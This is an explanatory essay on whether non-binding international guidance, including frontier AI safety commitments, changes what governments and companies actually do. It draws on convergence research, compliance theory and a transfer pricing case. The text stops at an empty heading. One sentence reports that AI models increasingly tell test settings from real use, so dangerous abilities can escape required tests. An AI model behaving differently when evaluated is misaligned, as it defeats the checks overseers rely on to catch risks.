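# When non-binding international guidance changes national AI safety practice

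## Non-binding guidance, and how to tell real change from nominal adoption

International bodies issue guidance that no state has a legal duty to follow. It covers how much capital banks should hold, how governments should police money laundering, how food makers should control contamination and, more recently, how developers should manage the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments endorse the same text and then act differently. One may write the guidance into law and send inspectors, while another copies it into a regulation that nobody enforces. Outsiders see endorsement first, but it is poor evidence of what authorities and companies do afterwards.

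At a summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, governments agreed in a joint declaration that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. They also asked for a review of the evidence. Just over two years later, the second edition of that review, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that most efforts to manage risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. On 9 November 2026, the French presidency released another text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government published it the next day as a diplomatic statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had also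 signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Call was too weak. Whether CeSIA is right depends on what the signatories do next.

### Soft law, treaties and technical standards

Soft law consists of rules, principles or guidance that states agree on or endorse without taking on a legal obligation to follow them. Lawyers disagree about exactly what the term covers. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, include non-binding instruments that create expectations, either because they affect how states read their binding obligations or because they amount to promises about future conduct. They also note a minority usage in which "soft" means imprecise. Scholars of AI governance use a broader definition. Gutierrez and Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, include any programme that creates substantial expectations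 that a government cannot directly enforce, so a company's own code of conduct qualifies. The puzzle about endorsement arises in a smaller set of texts, those that governments have endorsed.

Whether an arrangement is binding and how precise it is are separate matters. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places international arrangements on three scales: obligation (whether the rule legally binds), precision (whether it unambiguously defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether states have given a third party authority to interpret and apply it). An arrangement can be high on one scale and low on the others. A treaty, for example, is high on obligation but can be vague. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer bound its parties to commitments in general language, often worded as encouragement, and the precise rules came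 two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Technical standards bind nobody but specify conduct closely, and states and firms often have reason to follow them if they expect others to do the same. The Group of Seven (G7), the club of large advanced economies, rates low on all three scales.

High-level guidance states aims or principles and leaves the method to each country or company, so it is imprecise as well as non-binding. An example would be "Developers should assess severe risks before release." A technical standard would specify which test to run, on which version of a model, and what score counts as a pass.

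Most soft law on AI has been high-level. *Soft law 2.0* summarises a global review of 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, and classes 79 per cent of them as principles or as recommendations and strategies, and 9 per cent as standards. According to a Brookings account of the same database, about 30 per cent publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The database mixes companies' and charities' codes with governments' texts and predates current guidance on frontier AI, so it is better evidence of general practice in the field than of what governments have since agreed. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) points out that vague, general language makes compliance hard to measure, and that organisations sometimes adopt soft law to appear to be addressing a problem when they are not.

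### The bodies and the technology

Most of the older evidence on whether guidance works comes from four international bodies. One is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for banks and their supervisors. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial supervisor, KNF. Under the committee's charter its decisions have no legal force, yet member and non-member countries widely put its standards into domestic law, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes.

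The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members assess one another's compliance, and it publishes lists of countries whose controls it finds seriously deficient.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, created by the United Nations' food and health agencies, writes food standards and codes of hygienic practice. Governments can choose whether to adopt them, although world trade law refers to them.

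The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich, and issues guidance on subjects from the taxation of multinational companies to AI. Its AI Principles, published in 2019, are high-level guidance in the sense defined above.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches set danger levels. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Under such a framework, a developer tests, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it could or if the tests are inconclusive. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that possibility.

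### Five steps from endorsement to outcome

The path from an international text to a safer world has five steps: endorsement, national rule, enforcement, company conduct and outcome. Suppose an international body recommends that, before release, developers test whether frontier models can help people make biological weapons. A government endorses the recommendation by signing it. The recommendation becomes a national rule when the country's parliament or a ministry makes testing a legal duty. Enforcement requires a regulator with staff who can read test reports, demand missing ones and penalise developers that release a model before testing it. Company conduct changes if developers run tests they would otherwise have skipped, or hold a model back because of the results. The intended outcome is that fewer people get help with a biological weapon from an AI model.

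Guidance can stall at any of these points. Adoption is nominal when a government endorses a text or copies it into national rules without a matching change in enforcement or conduct. Real change is a change in what authorities enforce or companies do that would not have happened without the guidance. That last condition makes the second definition more demanding. A regulator that starts inspecting laboratories the year after a summit has changed its practice, but if it had already hired the inspectors for its own reasons, the summit did not cause the change.

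The steps can happen out of order. Developers published safety frameworks while most countries had no law requiring them, so a company may act before its government does. Faithful compliance also doesn't guarantee the intended outcome. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a developer could carry out every test a rule requires and still miss a dangerous ability.

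Research on how national policies become more alike has concentrated on the second step, adoption, largely because laws are what researchers can collect and compare. In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) confine their analysis to the policies that governments adopt, arguing that too many other things affect the results. They acknowledge that "the adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation."

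### Two measures of convergence

*Cross-national policy convergence* (Knill, 2005) defines policy convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. Knill lists several ways researchers have measured it and cites a fuller survey, *Is there convergence in convergence research?* (Heichel, Pape and Sommerer, 2005). Some studies measure whether laggards catch up with leaders, and others whether countries change places in a ranking. For guidance, the useful measures are how much countries' policies differ from each other and how far they are from a model policy.

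Spread is the standard deviation of the countries' scores. With n countries, scores x₁ to xₙ and a mean of m, it is

σ = √[ (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − m)² ].

When σ falls between two dates, countries have become more alike, and the literature calls this sigma-convergence. Distance requires a reference point, which can be the guidance itself. If full conformity scores g, the average distance is

D = (1/n) × Σ(g − xᵢ).

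A fall in D is a form of delta-convergence. When the guidance is at the top of the scale, D equals g minus the mean, so D falls as the mean rises. Holzinger and Knill use the mean to track the direction of change.

A hypothetical example shows how far written rules and actual practice can diverge. Five countries endorse the same guidance. An assessor gives each country two scores from 0 to 10, one for the text of its rules and one for what its regulator and companies do. The assessor scores them before the endorsement and again some years later.

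| | Rules before | Rules after | Practice before | Practice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Country B | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Country C | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Country D | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Country E | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Average distance to 10 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The five countries' written rules have become nearly identical, and their average distance from the guidance has shrunk by more than two thirds. The average distance between practice and the guidance fell only from 5.2 to 4.6, and the countries' practices now differ slightly more from one another. Countries B, D and E each improved their practice by one point, while A and C did not move. Country A is the clearest case of nominal adoption, because its rules rose by six points and its practice did not change. Across all five countries, the average gap between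 rules and practice widened from 0.6 points to 3.2.

Counting endorsements would show that all five countries had adopted the guidance, and counting laws would be hardly more informative. If a score of 8 or more counts as strong, the number of countries with strong rules rises from one to five, while the number with strong practice stays at one. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger, in *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*, call the mere presence of a policy the least demanding indicator. In their sample of 24 countries, the average adoption rate of 40 environmental policies rose from 11 per cent in 1970 to 78 per cent in 2000. By then, about 92 per cent of the countries had a policy on coliform bacteria in bathing water. But a legal limit does not guarantee clean water, and the limits themselves ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 bacteria per 100 millilitres, according to data in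 *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006).

Spread and distance can also mislead, particularly when countries that had no rule adopt one. Finland and Sweden, the only countries with a bathing-water limit in 1970, were also the only ones to relax it. Most of the countries that adopted a limit later chose 10,000, and the average limit rose from 1,000 in 1970 to 8,000 in 2000. Despite the higher average, Holzinger reads these figures as a move towards stricter regulation, because a lax limit is stricter than none.

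The result depends even more on whether two countries that both lack a policy count as alike. If they do, the environmental policies of the 24 countries diverged slightly, from 82 per cent of complete similarity in 1970 to 74 per cent in 2000. If they do not, similarity rose from 3 per cent to 65 per cent over the same period. Holzinger prefers the second method, which fits what happened to environmental law over those years. Anyone who compares national rules on frontier AI faces the same choice, because so few jurisdictions have any.

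The measured spread also depends on the formula. Some studies divide the standard deviation by the mean to adjust for the general level of the scores. In the five-country example, that would leave the spread of practice almost flat, at 0.445 before and 0.448 after, so the rise from 2.1 to 2.4 is too small to support much of a conclusion. The contrast between rules and practice appears with both formulas.

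### Why neither measure shows cause

Even if practice had improved a great deal in all five countries, the figures would not show whether the guidance contributed. Holzinger and Knill describe several ways that national policies become similar. A powerful state or a lender may impose a policy, or binding international law may require it. Governments may adjust their rules to compete for business, learn from one another, or adopt a policy model that an international body promotes. They may also face the same problem and independently arrive at the same answer. Non-binding guidance works by promoting a policy model, but the table would look the same if a serious accident with an AI model had alarmed five parliaments in the same year.

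Researchers have tried hardest to separate these causes in environmental policy, and *State of the art*, by Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill, reviews their attempts. Jänicke and Weidner compared thirty countries and attributed the convergence they found to the growing activity of international regimes and organisations, rather than to separate reactions to similar problems. Busch and Jörgens followed 22 policy innovations across 43 countries from 1945 to 2000 and reached a more mixed conclusion, finding that binding law, political and financial conditions, and independent responses to pressing problems had also each played a part. Convergence peaked around the United Nations environmental conferences of 1972 and 1992, but timing alone does not show that the conferences influenced governments, since a conference and a wave of new laws may both follow from the same rise in public concern.

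There is better evidence that policies can spread without a legal duty. In the sample of Knill and colleagues, the average adoption rate of policies that no international law required rose from 11 per cent in 1970 to 70 per cent in 2000, compared with 86 per cent for obligatory ones. These figures don't show how much of the increase came from international recommendations rather than imitation or domestic pressure. To credit guidance with the change, a researcher needs to estimate what governments would have done without it, for instance by looking at similar countries that never endorsed the text, or at practices in the same country that the text does not cover. Neither comparison is possible with five countries that all signed at once and are scored only on what they signed.

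## Four views of why guidance changes practice or fails to

Estimating what governments would have done without guidance requires some idea of how guidance could influence them. Emeziem (2025), in *Soft International Economic Law*, found that the field still lacks a cohesive theory of soft law and has few workable ways to measure its influence. Guidance may work because states gain by acting alike, because powerful states and markets put pressure on those that refuse, or because officials learn from comparing their results. Sceptics argue that governments often change only the paperwork. Much of the theory comes from research on treaties, and not all of it applies to non-binding texts.

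### Coordination

Some rules become worth following once enough others follow them. A developer that has to report its safety tests to five governments would rather fill in one form than five, and each regulator would rather receive results it can compare with those other regulators receive. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argued that such agreements are largely self-enforcing, so states lose little by leaving them non-binding. The legal scholar Bryan Druzin attributes the power of soft law to network effects, in which a standard, like a telephone system, becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

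Suppose ten countries each have their own format for test reports. Switching to a common format costs a country 4 units and saves it 1 unit for every other country that uses the same format, so if k others switch, its net gain is k − 4. A government that expects three others to switch would lose 1 unit by joining them, so it keeps its own format. If it expects all nine to switch, it gains 5 units by joining them. Ten separate formats and one common format are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what governments expect each other to do. An international body that publishes a format and gets all ten governments to endorse it on the same day can shift those expectations without changing any of the costs.

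If guidance works this way, adoption should be slow at first and speed up once the number of adopters passes a threshold. Inspectors and penalties should be unnecessary, and governments should have no reason to hide what they do, since a country that secretly keeps its own format hurts only itself. Precise guidance should work better than vague guidance, because countries cannot converge on a format that the text doesn't specify.

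Many safety rules, however, create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is better off if all comply but each does better still by cheating while the others comply. A developer that skips an expensive test saves money whether or not its competitors run theirs, and it gets to market sooner than those that do. Coordination can therefore explain why countries adopt the same reporting format, but not why any of them would pay for the test.

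### Pressure from powerful states and markets

A government may follow guidance it dislikes because refusing would do it more harm than complying. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argued that the states with the largest internal markets, above all the United States and the members of the European Union acting together, decide which regulations spread. Smaller states tend to follow when these great powers agree. Otherwise, the great powers promote rival standards or the international standard remains a sham.

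Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, set out the mechanism in more detail, using finance in the 1980s and 1990s. Regulators in the dominant financial centre, which for Simmons was chiefly the United States, adopt a new rule for domestic reasons. The rule changes what firms elsewhere can earn, which gives foreign regulators a reason either to copy it or to do the opposite. If the foreign reaction does the dominant centre a lot of harm, its regulators have reason to spend political effort on changing it, as long as the effort does not outweigh the harm. Otherwise they leave the foreign regulators alone. They do not withdraw their own rule, because their home market is too big for foreign competition to force a retreat. In 2000 the American stock market made up nearly half the value of the world's stock markets.

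The outcome therefore depends on whether other regulators gain by copying the leader and whether the leader suffers if they don't. The table gives the prediction for each combination, with the case Simmons used to illustrate it.

| | Large harm to the leader if others do not copy | Little harm to the leader if others do not copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Markets drive harmonisation. An international body spreads information and gives technical help. Case: bank capital. | Markets drive harmonisation, country by country and firm by firm. An international body adds little beyond a reference point and an appearance of joint decision. Case: accounting rules for companies selling shares. |
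| **Others gain by resisting** | Harmonisation happens only under political pressure. The leader acts alone if it can identify the sources of harm, and otherwise backs a body that monitors and punishes. Case: money laundering. | Little harmonisation, and a weak international body. Case: information sharing among securities regulators. |

Countries have an incentive to copy some rules but not others. A bank that meets a well-known capital standard looks safer to the banks that lend to it, so its home regulator has good reason to adopt the standard. But a country that offers bank secrecy can charge more for it as other countries tighten their rules, so it has less reason to follow them.

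Accounting came closest to harmonisation by the market alone. The American securities regulator required any company listed on an American exchange to report under American rules. When Daimler-Benz first did so, its 1993 profit of DM615 million under German rules became a loss of DM1.8 billion. European companies adopted the American rules, or somewhat looser international ones, to reach American investors, even though American officials had little reason to care which rules German companies used at home. The committee that wrote the international standards knew its standards had little credibility unless the American regulator accepted them, and those the regulator accepted were close to its own.

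Simmons acknowledged that information sharing fitted the framework badly. The framework predicted little harmonisation, because regulators had reasons to guard what they knew about their own firms and the harm to the United States seemed limited. But by the end of 1997, American regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements and British regulators had forty-five, most of them non-binding memoranda. Simmons concluded that the harm had probably been greater than first assumed. That may be right, but a framework is hard to refute if its user can re-estimate the harm after seeing the result. Simmons recognised that specifying the harm in advance was the main difficulty in applying the framework elsewhere.

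The research design is also limited because it uses one case for each combination, and the United States dominated finance in all four. The cases can show how a dominant state's influence varies with incentives, but not what would happen without a dominant state.

*Even Giants* (2005) argues that a jurisdiction's influence over international rules depends on its regulatory capacity as well as the size of its market. Pressure can also come from outside government. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), large banks and regulators in poorer countries have strong incentives to converge on international banking standards because they want a better reputation with foreign investors and regulators.

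When countries benefit from copying the leader, the pressure view can look much like coordination. In a coordination problem, every country prefers the common standard to having none, whereas in Simmons's account smaller financial centres may have preferred that the United States had never introduced its rule. They adapt because they cannot return to the earlier situation. On this view, guidance has little influence of its own. Adoption should follow changes in the leader's rules or in access to its market, and weaken when the leader loses interest.

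### Learning through reports and peer review

Officials often describe compliance instead as a problem that governments solve together. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known case for this view. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives three reasons to expect states to keep their agreements. The first is economy of effort. Governments cannot constantly recalculate the costs and benefits of every commitment, so ministries follow the rule already in place, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade the others. The second is that agreements reflect interests that the negotiations helped to shape. The third is that states feel obliged to obey treaties because treaties are law. The third reason applies least well to soft law, but the first two don't depend on legal force.

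The claim about interests is that states sign what suits them, and that preparing a negotiating position forces them to work out what that is. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department had to clear its draft position with nine other bodies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the trade representative. The same process then continues between governments, often for years. Officials come to see the problem differently, and some of them later have to run the system they designed. In the early years of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, many of the officials at its meetings had drafted its rules and would have been embarrassed to break them.

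If states are generally willing to comply, failures must have other causes. Chayes and Chayes and like-minded scholars pointed to ambiguous wording, governments that lack the staff or money to do what they promised, and social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. They recommended better dispute resolution, technical and financial help, and greater openness about what each country does. They were sceptical of sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

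Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, turned learning into a design for institutions, which they call experimentalist governance. It works as a cycle:

1. Central and local authorities, together with outside groups, agree on provisional goals and on ways to measure progress.
2. Local authorities choose their own methods.
3. In return for that freedom they report regularly and submit to peer review, in which others compare their results with those of authorities that used different methods.
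4. All of them revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in the light of the comparison.

Sabel and Zeitlin, in *Learning from Difference*, had described a similar structure in the European Union, with framework goals as broad as full employment or "good water status". The case for broad goals is that nobody knows the best method in advance. A uniform rule fits some countries badly, and they may respond with what Sabel and Zeitlin call "sham compliance". Anne-Marie Slaughter, in *A New World Order* (2004), emphasised the people involved. She argued that regulators who meet regularly exchange information, copy methods that work and come to care about their standing with foreign counterparts.

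Data privacy, one of Sabel and Zeitlin's examples, supports the argument but also complicates it. The European Union required foreign firms to meet its privacy rules as a condition of doing business there. The United States negotiated an arrangement under which American firms followed a version of those rules, supervised by an American regulator. That regulator interpreted its role broadly, and American states passed laws requiring firms to disclose breaches. Large companies responded by building privacy goals into their risk management, and their practice then informed the European debate about revising the law. The companies learned a good deal, but the process began with a threat to their access to the European market.

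Sabel and Zeitlin still see a role for pressure alongside learning. For financial standards, they favour broad principles backed by peer review, assessments by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and restricted market access for jurisdictions that fail to conform. They caution that several of the systems they describe are young and may not work as intended. Evidence for learning in its purer form would be practice that improves after each round of review, including in countries that face no penalty, and guidance that changes in response to the findings.

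### Nominal adoption

In their classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that outsiders regard as proper, such as a planning department or an evaluation procedure, because these bring legitimacy and resources. Since the structures may not suit the daily work, managers keep the two apart and avoid close inspection. This satisfies outsiders while staff carry on as before.

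Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock apply a similar idea to states. They borrow a term from biology, isomorphic mimicry, for governments that copy the outward form of successful institutions without their function. A country passes a model law and opens an agency with the right name. Donors and foreign investors can see and reward both. Nobody rewards the slow work of training inspectors, so it doesn't happen. Worse, the new agency makes the country look reformed, which relieves the pressure to build anything that works.

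The incentives that *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* describes could produce this result. A regulator that wants a good reputation with foreign investors needs them to believe it applies the international standard, and if they can't check, the text of the law may be enough to convince them. Andrew Walter, writing about hidden non-compliance in East Asian banking, adds that governments comply only on paper when real compliance would hurt powerful firms at home. High adoption figures don't rule this out. All 129 countries in a survey that Simmons cites had some form of capital requirement for banks by 1994, and 92 per cent reportedly followed an approach like the Basel Committee's. But the survey recorded only the rules, and Simmons left open how well countries would implement them.

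A gap between law and practice doesn't prove that a government is pretending, though. Chayes and Chayes would expect a gap wherever a willing government lacks trained staff. How the gap changes over time is more informative. If the government lacks capacity, the gap should narrow as money and training arrive. If the government adopted the rule for show, the gap should persist even in countries that could afford enforcement, and it should be widest where compliance is hard for outsiders to check.

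### The selection problem

Governments appear to keep their international promises without much punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the high compliance rates but rejected the inference that learning explains them. Because of the selection problem, in which states choose which agreements to make, they may endorse only what they would have done anyway.

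Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district without cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras that lost rehearsal time may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler, so counting mistakes is useless without allowing for the difficulty of the piece.

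For international agreements, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation: how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They used a model of two countries setting tariffs to show why depth should matter. Let C be a country's gain in each period when both keep the agreement, D its gain in a period when it cheats and the other does not, and N its gain after cooperation has broken down. If the other side responds to cheating by suspending cooperation for T periods, keeping the agreement pays when

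D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (C − N),

where δ is the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the temptation to cheat and the right side is the loss from punishment. With δ at 0.95, as in their example, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for punishment that never ends. As the agreed tariff cut gets deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In the model, a cut of 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment to hold. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

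Most soft law provides no punishment for cheating. On this view, governments will therefore keep only the commitments they would gain nothing by breaking, unless markets, peers or powerful states impose penalties of their own.

Considerable historical evidence supports this argument. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, enforcement grew as commitments deepened. GATT members had used authorised sanctions only once, but GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, automatically approved retaliation unless all members objected. Downs and colleagues also gave counterexamples, including the START agreement, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by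 about 40 per cent without strong enforcement. However, they doubted whether the plans of a collapsing Soviet Union were a fair baseline for judging that cut. They described their measures of depth as crude.

Chayes and Chayes had offered a partial answer three years earlier. They agreed that negotiators weaken an agreement when they doubt the parties will comply, but thought a loose agreement might lead to more serious attention to the problem. Their account of negotiation also makes depth hard to measure. If years of talks change what governments want, their conduct when they sign already reflects some of the talks' effect, and the agreement may seem to require little change because much of it has already happened.

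The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how hard this disagreement is to resolve. Downs and colleagues considered the protocol shallow, citing research that found it codified reductions polluters were willing to make voluntarily, and noted that most of the cuts came before ratification. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014) uses the same protocol to illustrate how open-ended goals and periodic review solve problems. The first intergovernmental conference on ozone took place in 1977, ten years before governments signed the protocol, so the timing of the cuts doesn't show whether they reflect plans companies already had or a decade of international discussion. The reply therefore shows that a shallow agreement is compatible with real influence, but it provides no evidence that the influence occurred.

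### Six points on which the views part

If states would have acted anyway, as the selection view holds, none of the other explanations is needed. Selection is more likely if practices or countries outside the guidance change at the same pace as those it covers. A change that begins among officials who took part in the talks, before any penalty or market reward exists, would support the learning view. Adoption that accelerates as more partners join suggests coordination, and adoption that follows a new rule in a large market suggests pressure.

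The views also differ on whether governments can hide non-compliance and whether they would want to. Much depends on observability, meaning how easily an outsider can check whether someone is following the guidance. One test is to compare how well a country follows two rules, one that anyone can check and one that only an inspector with access to confidential records can check. If the country follows both equally well, it probably sees some benefit in them or has learned to value them. If it follows only the rule that anyone can check, it is reacting to its audience, as expected under both the pressure and nominal adoption views.

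Sabel and Zeitlin regard broad guidance as an advantage because it lets each country or company find a method that fits. On the coordination view, breadth is a defect because it leaves everyone unsure what to converge on. Those who suspect that adoption is nominal expect companies to respond to a broad principle by producing a document. Evidence of learning has to come from inside organisations, in changed decisions such as withdrawing a product or redesigning a process after a review. If companies produce longer policy papers and make the same decisions as before, breadth has mainly helped them to avoid change.

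Linking guidance to binding law could matter because governments respect legal obligations, as Chayes and Chayes believe, or because the link lets trading partners penalise countries that ignore the guidance. The clearest evidence would come from guidance that stays the same while a treaty changes its legal weight. If adoption rises only in countries that could realistically face a dispute, pressure explains the rise better than respect for law. Where the guidance deals purely with coordination, the new legal status should make almost no difference.

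The pressure view and the sceptical view disagree about blacklists such as the FATF's. Supporters of the pressure view expect blacklists to work when banks and investors avoid listed countries. Sceptics expect a listed government to pass whatever laws will get it removed and then relax. Both groups expect new laws soon after a listing, so researchers can't use those laws to tell which view is right. They could learn more from prosecutions and the treatment of suspicious customers, especially if they follow both for several years after the country leaves the list. Those who hold the learning view also worry that governments will stop reporting their failures candidly if doing so can get them listed.

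Whether guidance needs a strong state behind it is hardest to judge from the older research, because the United States was dominant in all of Simmons's cases. Drezner's and Simmons's arguments imply that convergence will weaken if the strongest state withdraws. A coordination standard should survive if enough countries already use it. Experimentalist governance should also survive, since Sabel and Zeitlin designed it for a world in which no single actor can impose a solution. The informative cases are those in which the strongest state helped write the guidance and then delayed or abandoned it, leaving other countries to decide whether to go ahead.

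## Would states have done it anyway? Transfer pricing rules in tax

Researchers learn little about a rule's influence from countries that followed it before endorsing it. They learn more from a country that openly refused international guidance and later adopted it, as Brazil did in corporate tax. From 1996, Brazil taxed trade within multinational groups by its own method, and it recorded in a 2011 OECD text that it did not apply the OECD's guidelines. A Brazilian law that became mandatory in January 2024 follows the OECD's method.

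### Why countries want a common method

Companies in the same multinational group sell each other goods, services, patents and loans, and transfer pricing is how they set the prices. Since one owner controls both buyer and seller, the price does not change the group's total profit before tax, but it determines how much of that profit each country can tax. Groups can use it to move profit to places with low tax rates. Vega (2012), in *International Governance through Soft Law*, cites an estimate that, at the margin, governments lose more than 65 per cent of the extra revenue from a unilateral tax increase because companies shift income elsewhere.

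Under the arm's length principle, which the OECD recommends, tax authorities calculate the profit of each company in a group as if it had dealt with an independent company in the same circumstances. They look for comparable sales between unrelated firms and adjust the group's price if it differs. Often no comparable sale exists, because many groups were formed to avoid buying on the market. The main alternative, formulary apportionment, adds up the group's worldwide profit and divides it among countries using a formula that might count sales and employees.

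Suppose a group makes machines in country A for 200 and sells them to its own distributor in country B, which resells them for 300. With no other costs, the group earns 100. If the price between the two companies is p, the profit is p − 200 in A and 300 − p in B, which always adds up to 100. Country A looks at independent distributors, finds that they keep a tenth of the resale price, and concludes that p should be 270. That leaves 70 to tax in A. Country B's law presumes that every importer keeps a fifth, which puts p at 240 and leaves 60 to tax in B. Together they tax 130, which is 30 more than the group earned, because their prices differ by 30. If both countries tax profit at 25 per cent, the group pays 32.5 instead of 25.

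| | Profit taxed in A | Profit taxed in B | Tax in A | Tax in B | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country uses its own method | 70 | 60 | 17.5 | 15 | 32.5 |
| Both use A's comparisons | 70 | 30 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Both use B's fixed margin | 40 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The overlap disappears if A and B use the same method, but A collects 7.5 more under its own method than under B's, and B collects 7.5 less. The group bears the cost of the disagreement, and as long as it keeps trading, neither treasury gains by adopting the other's method.

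The countries benefit from a common method only if double taxation drives business away. If the group cut its trade between the two countries by more than half, A would collect less than 8.75 and B less than 7.5, so each would do better to accept the other's method. A smaller cut might be enough to persuade a government that also counts the lost jobs.

Vega, following the political scientist Claudio Radaelli, describes transfer pricing as a coordination game with a conflict over shares, in which countries want a common standard but disagree about which one. Vega accepts that the earlier decision about whether to cooperate at all can look more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a small country may prefer to become a tax haven.

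### The legal status of the guidance

States have not created a binding multilateral regime for income tax like the one for trade (Christians 2010, *Networks, Norms, and National Tax Policy*). Instead, pairs of countries sign binding treaties to avoid double taxation, and most of these treaties follow a model convention from the OECD or the United Nations. Article 9 of both models contains the arm's length principle. According to Lasiński-Sulecki (2014, *OECD Guidelines. Between Soft-Law and Hard-Law in Transfer Pricing Matters*), its wording is general and leaves much to national law.

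The detail is in two non-binding OECD texts, the commentary on the model convention and the Transfer Pricing Guidelines. The Guidelines explain how to find an arm's length price. In 1995, the OECD's governing Council recommended that member countries follow them. This creates no legal duty, but the Council expects governments to do their best to comply.

The commentary on Article 9 has pointed to the OECD's transfer pricing guidance since 1992. A 2025 update names the Guidelines as the standard for deciding when tax authorities may adjust a company's profits, according to PwC's *2025 OECD Model Convention Updates on Transfer Pricing Aspects*. Vega cites one scholar who thinks governments that voted for the commentary may have to follow it, but reports that most lawyers disagree. Some governments have settled the question in their own treaties. In 2003, Japan and the United States agreed through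 diplomatic notes to interpret their treaty according to the latest version of the Guidelines, so an OECD revision could change how a binding treaty works without new negotiations.

Christians (2007), in *Hard Law and Soft Law in International Taxation*, argued that labels such as "soft law" matter because they imply something about how tax norms form and how countries should respond. The label can suggest that influential people spread the norms through international networks. In Vega's history, the US government also played a large part. The League of Nations' draft treaties already referred to the arm's length standard, but the US Treasury wrote the first detailed rules in 1968. The United States then campaigned for international cooperation and greatly influenced discussions at the OECD, which published its first report on transfer pricing in 1979. A dominant state therefore helped to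 choose the standard, even if other countries later had their own reasons to coordinate on it.

### References in law and in court

In a report to its Council, the OECD (2025) found that 15 of its 38 member countries refer to the Guidelines in their primary law and another 12 in regulations or administrative guidance. The remaining 11 said that their rules were consistent with the Guidelines or that they used the Guidelines to interpret or apply the law. The report also covers the Inclusive Framework, a forum of 147 countries and territories working against tax avoidance by multinationals. Of its 109 members outside the OECD, 79 have put the arm's length principle into law, and 63 of those use the Guidelines to write or interpret their rules.

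The OECD has invited countries outside the organisation to adhere to the recommendation since 2017, but none has. Dozens of governments still wrote the text into their rules or relied on it without endorsing it, so counting endorsements would have understated its influence.

The evidence about audits is weaker. Apart from one reporting standard, which member countries check by peer review, the OECD has no procedure for assessing whether countries apply the Guidelines. It relies mainly on what governments report. Of the 26 member governments that answered its survey, 25 said their auditors used the Guidelines. Only two thirds of the business respondents said tax authorities applied them, including the latest revisions, although 82 per cent said the Guidelines came up in virtually every transfer pricing case. The OECD's country profiles have the same weakness because, as the OECD notes, the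 countries supply the answers themselves.

Court rulings are better evidence because they affect how much tax a company owes. Vega found that courts in Canada, Germany, Italy, Kenya, Spain and Switzerland had taken the Guidelines into account, mostly where national law lacked detail. Kenya was not an OECD member and had no transfer pricing guidance of its own when Unilever's local company challenged a tax assessment. The High Court relied partly on the Guidelines to decide the case in 2005, and the judge wrote that ignoring internationally accepted principles would be "fool-hardy" if they did not conflict with Kenyan law.

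An Australian court, however, declined in 2010 to use the Guidelines to interpret the statute and treated them as part of the lawyers' arguments. American and French judgments almost never referred to the Guidelines.

### Different practice under the same principle

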